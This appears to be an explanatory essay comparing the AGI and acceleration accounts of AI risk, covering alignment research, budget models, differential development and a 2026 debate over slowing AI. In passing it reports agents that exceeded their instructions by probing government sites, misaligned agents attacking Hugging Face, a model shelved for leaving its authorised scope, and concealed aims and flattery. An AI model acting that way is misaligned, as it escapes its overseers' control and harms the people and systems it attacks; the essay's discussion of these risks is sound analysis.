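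Limits on frontier AI help under both accounts, but violations matter more if the danger is AGI itself. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses a 2002 paper in which Bostrom argued that a ban on a profitable technology can't prevent every violation. A little smuggling of ozone-destroying chemicals does little damage, but one breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. An AGI that escaped control would be more like the robots, so someone who fears AGI needs a limit that is almost never broken, while someone who fears acceleration could accept one that most developers obey.

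Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of leaky bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though a determined burglar could get in. He also mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips and which the United States has pressed to restrict sales to China. A bottleneck like this makes limits on AI easier to enforce than limits on, for example, genetic engineering.

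The two accounts differ more over slowing all technology. In the formal models, a slower pace helps mainly when safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it, or when simultaneous inventions make one another more dangerous. If a slowdown also held back vaccines and better laws, even someone who fears acceleration would gain little from it. Someone who fears AGI would be delaying everything to delay one invention, when a limit on frontier AI could delay it as long while giving up much less.

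Disease surveillance, such as testing sewage for new viruses, works against any outbreak, whether its source is a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature. It would also hinder a hostile AI that tried to use disease. But a superintelligence could look for a weapon nobody had prepared for, so this kind of defence is most useful against weaker systems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising on policy well before an intelligence explosion. They complain that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the best models available to the public. They also cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

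That result is encouraging if the AI is right and well-meaning. The same persuasive ability would be dangerous in a system with goals of its own, and a minister who can't follow an AI adviser's reasoning may be unable to tell which kind of system it is. Someone who fears AGI could therefore welcome a good forecasting tool but object to officials handing decisions to the most capable systems. An obedient AI could also be a bad adviser if its developers train it to flatter the people it advises.

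### Whether alignment work backfires

The two accounts conflict most sharply over alignment research. People who accept the AGI account see it as the obvious thing to fund, but Nielsen thinks much of it speeds progress towards catastrophe.

His argument starts with the kind of safety that markets provide well. After the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed three times in a year, its sales never recovered and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people or takes decades to appear. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which removed the danger customers could see but damaged the ozone layer.

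Nielsen thinks a lot of alignment research produces the first kind of safety. For example, companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, partly because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. Safer products bring in more money, which pays for more powerful models, and those models will contain more knowledge of biology and physics, including how to make weapons. But companies have little commercial reason to pay for society's defences against those weapons.

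A well-aligned model also doesn't stop anyone from building a badly aligned one. In 2020 GPT-3 seemed huge and was very expensive to train. Nielsen notes that four years later many openly available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. Even if careful developers build the first AGI systems, careless or hostile ones will build others soon afterwards if the cost falls in the same way.

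Nielsen accepts that alignment research reduces some risks, but he argues that it helps overall only if work on governance and other defences advances about as fast. He thinks this work is far behind.

One reader of his talk replied that defences only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could give lasting protection. Another added that companies are racing towards superintelligence anyway, and that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the result friendly to humans. He thought the problem might take people 20 or 50 years to solve on their own, but that AI could do years of the work in months.

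In his 2024 notes, Nielsen himself came close to the critics' view. He found it "at least plausible" that people will need superintelligence to speed up protective technologies. If they do need it, somebody has to solve alignment, because they could hardly use a superintelligence they couldn't control for this purpose.

His argument also has a gap. If companies already have a commercial reason to do this research, they will do most of it anyway, and charity funding for it will change little, for better or worse. Charities could instead fund work that customers wouldn't pay for, such as checking whether a model conceals its aims, which seems less likely to boost sales.

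But the two kinds of research increasingly overlap. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so a better way to keep agents within bounds would have let the company release a more powerful product. This is evidence for Nielsen's view. As customers give AI systems more freedom to act, research that prevents a takeover may increasingly make those systems more useful to customers too.

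The same dispute arises over whole companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the strategy of Anthropic, the company he runs. He wants a "race to the top" in which rivals copy careful practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough, and he points out that a company can set an example from second place.

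Both sides could be right about the direction of these effects and disagree only about their size. Suppose new weapons will become possible some years before defences against them are ready, and each year of exposure carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If alignment research brings the weapons forward by one year without changing when the defences arrive, it adds about one percentage point of risk. A programme that cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 5% would then be worthwhile unless it brought the weapons forward by about five years or more. At an annual risk of 5%, bringing them forward by one year would cancel the benefit.

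Better evidence on four questions would do the most to settle the dispute:

1. How much sooner do powerful models arrive because of alignment research? Release dates, sales and investment after a new safety technique would help answer this, especially if the technique came from outside the companies.
2. How long does it take others to match a leading model without its safeguards? If it takes years, an aligned system has time to help build defences. If it takes weeks, it has very little.
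3. Does AI help defenders more than attackers? The answer may differ between fields, since a company can repair software in hours but a vaccine takes months to test and distribute.
4. Can people control a superintelligence at all? One reader of Nielsen's talk argued that if they can, companies and countries should coordinate its development, and that if they can't, pausing makes more sense.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer in time for the answer to be useful. Evidence on the other three is already available in principle, though companies hold much of it.

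### How the best split of a budget changes

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between alignment research and resilience, meaning disease surveillance, better institutions and other protection against dangerous technology in general. It doesn't know which account is right, but under either one the risk with no spending is 20%. If the AGI account is right, only alignment spending reduces the risk, and every $20 million halves it. If the acceleration account is right, only resilience spending reduces the risk, at the same rate.

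If p is the probability the foundation gives to the AGI picture and a is its alignment spending in millions of dollars, the expected risk is

20% × [p × 2^(−a/20) + (1 − p) × 2^(−(100 − a)/20)]

The best split is the one where moving another dollar in either direction would make no difference. It is

a = 50 + 10 × log₂(p/(1 − p))

If the two accounts are equally likely, the foundation should spend $50 million on each, which leaves a risk of 3.5%. Spending everything on one would leave an average risk of 10.3%, because there is a 50% chance that it would be the wrong one. Each time the odds in favour of the AGI account double, the foundation should move another $10 million into alignment.

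This assumes that alignment research has no effect on the other danger, which is exactly what Nielsen and his critics dispute. To include Nielsen's view, suppose every $40 million spent on alignment also doubles the risk if the acceleration picture is right. To include his critics' view, suppose it halves that risk because aligned AI helps with defence. The best alignment spending, in millions of dollars, is then:

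| Probability of the AGI picture | No side effect | Alignment work hastens danger | Aligned AI helps defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 19 | 53 |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 80 |
| 80% | 70 | 51 | 100 |

If the two accounts are equally likely, the answer changes by $45 million depending on who is right about side effects. If there are no side effects, raising confidence in the AGI picture from 20% to 80% changes the answer by $40 million. With these numbers, a foundation would learn slightly more from finding out whether alignment research backfires than from finding out which account is more likely.

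The rates are invented, and real ones would probably differ between the two kinds of spending. Extra money may achieve much less in a field with few good researchers, for example. Both dangers may be real, and someone who thinks so can use p for the AGI picture's share of the combined risk. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10% and the total risk from the sources that best fit the acceleration picture at 8.7%. With those estimates and no side effects, $52 million would go to alignment.

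### Changing the order of inventions

People who doubt that anyone can slow technology as a whole often try to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Nielsen shows with several examples that it is often hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one can launch a first strike with less fear of retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker by protecting his own side. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

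Superintelligence is the hardest example to classify as protective or dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom thought it was desirable to develop it early because it would reduce other risks, particularly those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on it protective. He wonders whether people simply call a technology protective if it helps against whatever they fear most at the time.

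The difference between the two accounts may explain some of the disagreement about alignment. Someone who fears AGI would see alignment research as the protective technology and want it to come before more capable systems, but someone who accepts Nielsen's argument would want to slow some of that research down.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone central control, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Bostrom's version includes no preference against central control, and his 2002 list of promising technologies included surveillance.

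Nielsen's variant, "coceleration", means speeding up safety and capabilities together. Nielsen defines safety broadly to include protection that companies have no reason to sell and protection outside the technology itself, such as laws or immunity to a disease. Unlike Bostrom's version, coceleration doesn't require anyone to sort inventions into good and bad. But if safety can't keep up with capabilities, people who favour coceleration have to accept either growing danger or a slowdown. Nielsen suggests imagining a world where progress in governance sets the pace for the market, which would mean slowing down whenever governance fell behind.

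A single agency able to screen every order for synthetic DNA in the world would fit Bostrom's definition well, but someone who favours d/acc would worry about who ran the agency and would prefer defences that worked without it. If an AI model sped up all of biology, Bostrom's principle would favour holding it back unless it helped defenders more than attackers. D/acc would favour building the defensive parts, and coceleration would allow the whole model if protection improved just as fast.

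None of the three works well against an attack that has no adequate defence. Nielsen accepts that, in that case, people might have to suppress the research that leads to such attacks.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a test for which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. A problem can't wait if it will arrive before AI can solve it, or if the chance to solve it will disappear before then. It also makes sense to start early on anything that would make AI's help available sooner or ensure that people can use it.

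Preventing early grabs for power therefore can't wait. Other problems will arise later but also need attention early. The norms countries are now forming on autonomous weapons may decide how large their drone armies become. Countries are also likely to reach major agreements on outer space by about 2027, and these could last for decades, since the last important one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

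People can sometimes postpone a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out how to divide those systems fairly. They think most work on nanotechnology and on technology for altering people's preferences can wait because both will probably come late, though they want a few people to develop expertise in them now.

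Alignment can't wait under this test, because people need aligned AI before they can leave anything else to it. Disease surveillance can't wait either, since a pandemic could come before aligned AI does. Drafting detailed rules for technologies that only a superintelligence could invent can probably wait.

The test works best if superintelligence arrives soon and does what people want. If superintelligence takes 60 years to arrive, a government that postponed a problem because it expected AI to solve it will have left people unprotected for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Setting a date in advance to stop waiting for AI's help would make postponing a problem less risky.

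### The 2026 debate over slowing down

In 2026 AI companies began to argue for slowing down, though not always for the same reasons. Amodei's case changed over the year, but in both January and June he was concerned about lagging institutions. In a January essay that Quartz quotes, he doubted whether social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power people were about to receive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

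"Pacing the Frontier" was the title of a public letter in July, and Amodei linked to the letter when he used the phrase in September. The title is about speed, which worries people who hold either account, so the title alone doesn't show which danger the letter's supporters had in mind.

By September, Amodei was more worried about control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI increasingly builds AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

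Amodei also argues that society needs time for public debate, so his reasons cover both accounts. But he would use the extra time mainly to make AI controllable. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* says he would use it for better operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. He therefore proposes slower progress, the natural remedy for acceleration, mainly to address the danger described in the AGI account.

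He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His view matches the formal models, in which delay reduces the risk from a transition only if people use the time to prepare.

The training pauses were mostly about control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training in August. In September, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the September pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment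 and security efforts*. Amodei's September essay cites that post on the danger of losing control.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, with an exception for safety work. A regulator could block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

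Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. The company has recently finished training a new model about every six weeks, so 14 days is a third of the time between models, while 60 to 90 days would be about one and a half to two times as long as that gap. The longer wait could change how Anthropic develops AI, but 14 days may have little effect.

Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their stated reason is loss of control. A ban follows from that concern more naturally than a waiting period does, because a 90-day delay makes such a system safer only if researchers learn enough in that time to control it.

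Others object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, especially through the head of a company that is winning the race. His concern about institutions is a reason for public rules rather than for going faster.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, distrusts the regulator as well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves. This is a smaller-scale version of the liberal objection to Bostrom's surveillance. It means that stronger institutions need limits on their own power, though it doesn't show that fast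 progress is safe.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give institutions more time to prepare for criminals and other outside users. It would do much less to prevent a loss of control, which can happen before release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI.

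The strongest political opposition is about rivalry between countries. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American control of the technology. Each side fears that the other will have powerful AI that works as intended. Neither objection depends on AI disobeying or on laws falling behind.

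Amodei shares some of this fear. He rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep American export restrictions while seeking a safety agreement with China. If those restrictions stay, Chinese leaders will be hard to persuade that a slowdown isn't meant to keep them behind. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit the pace of AI development.
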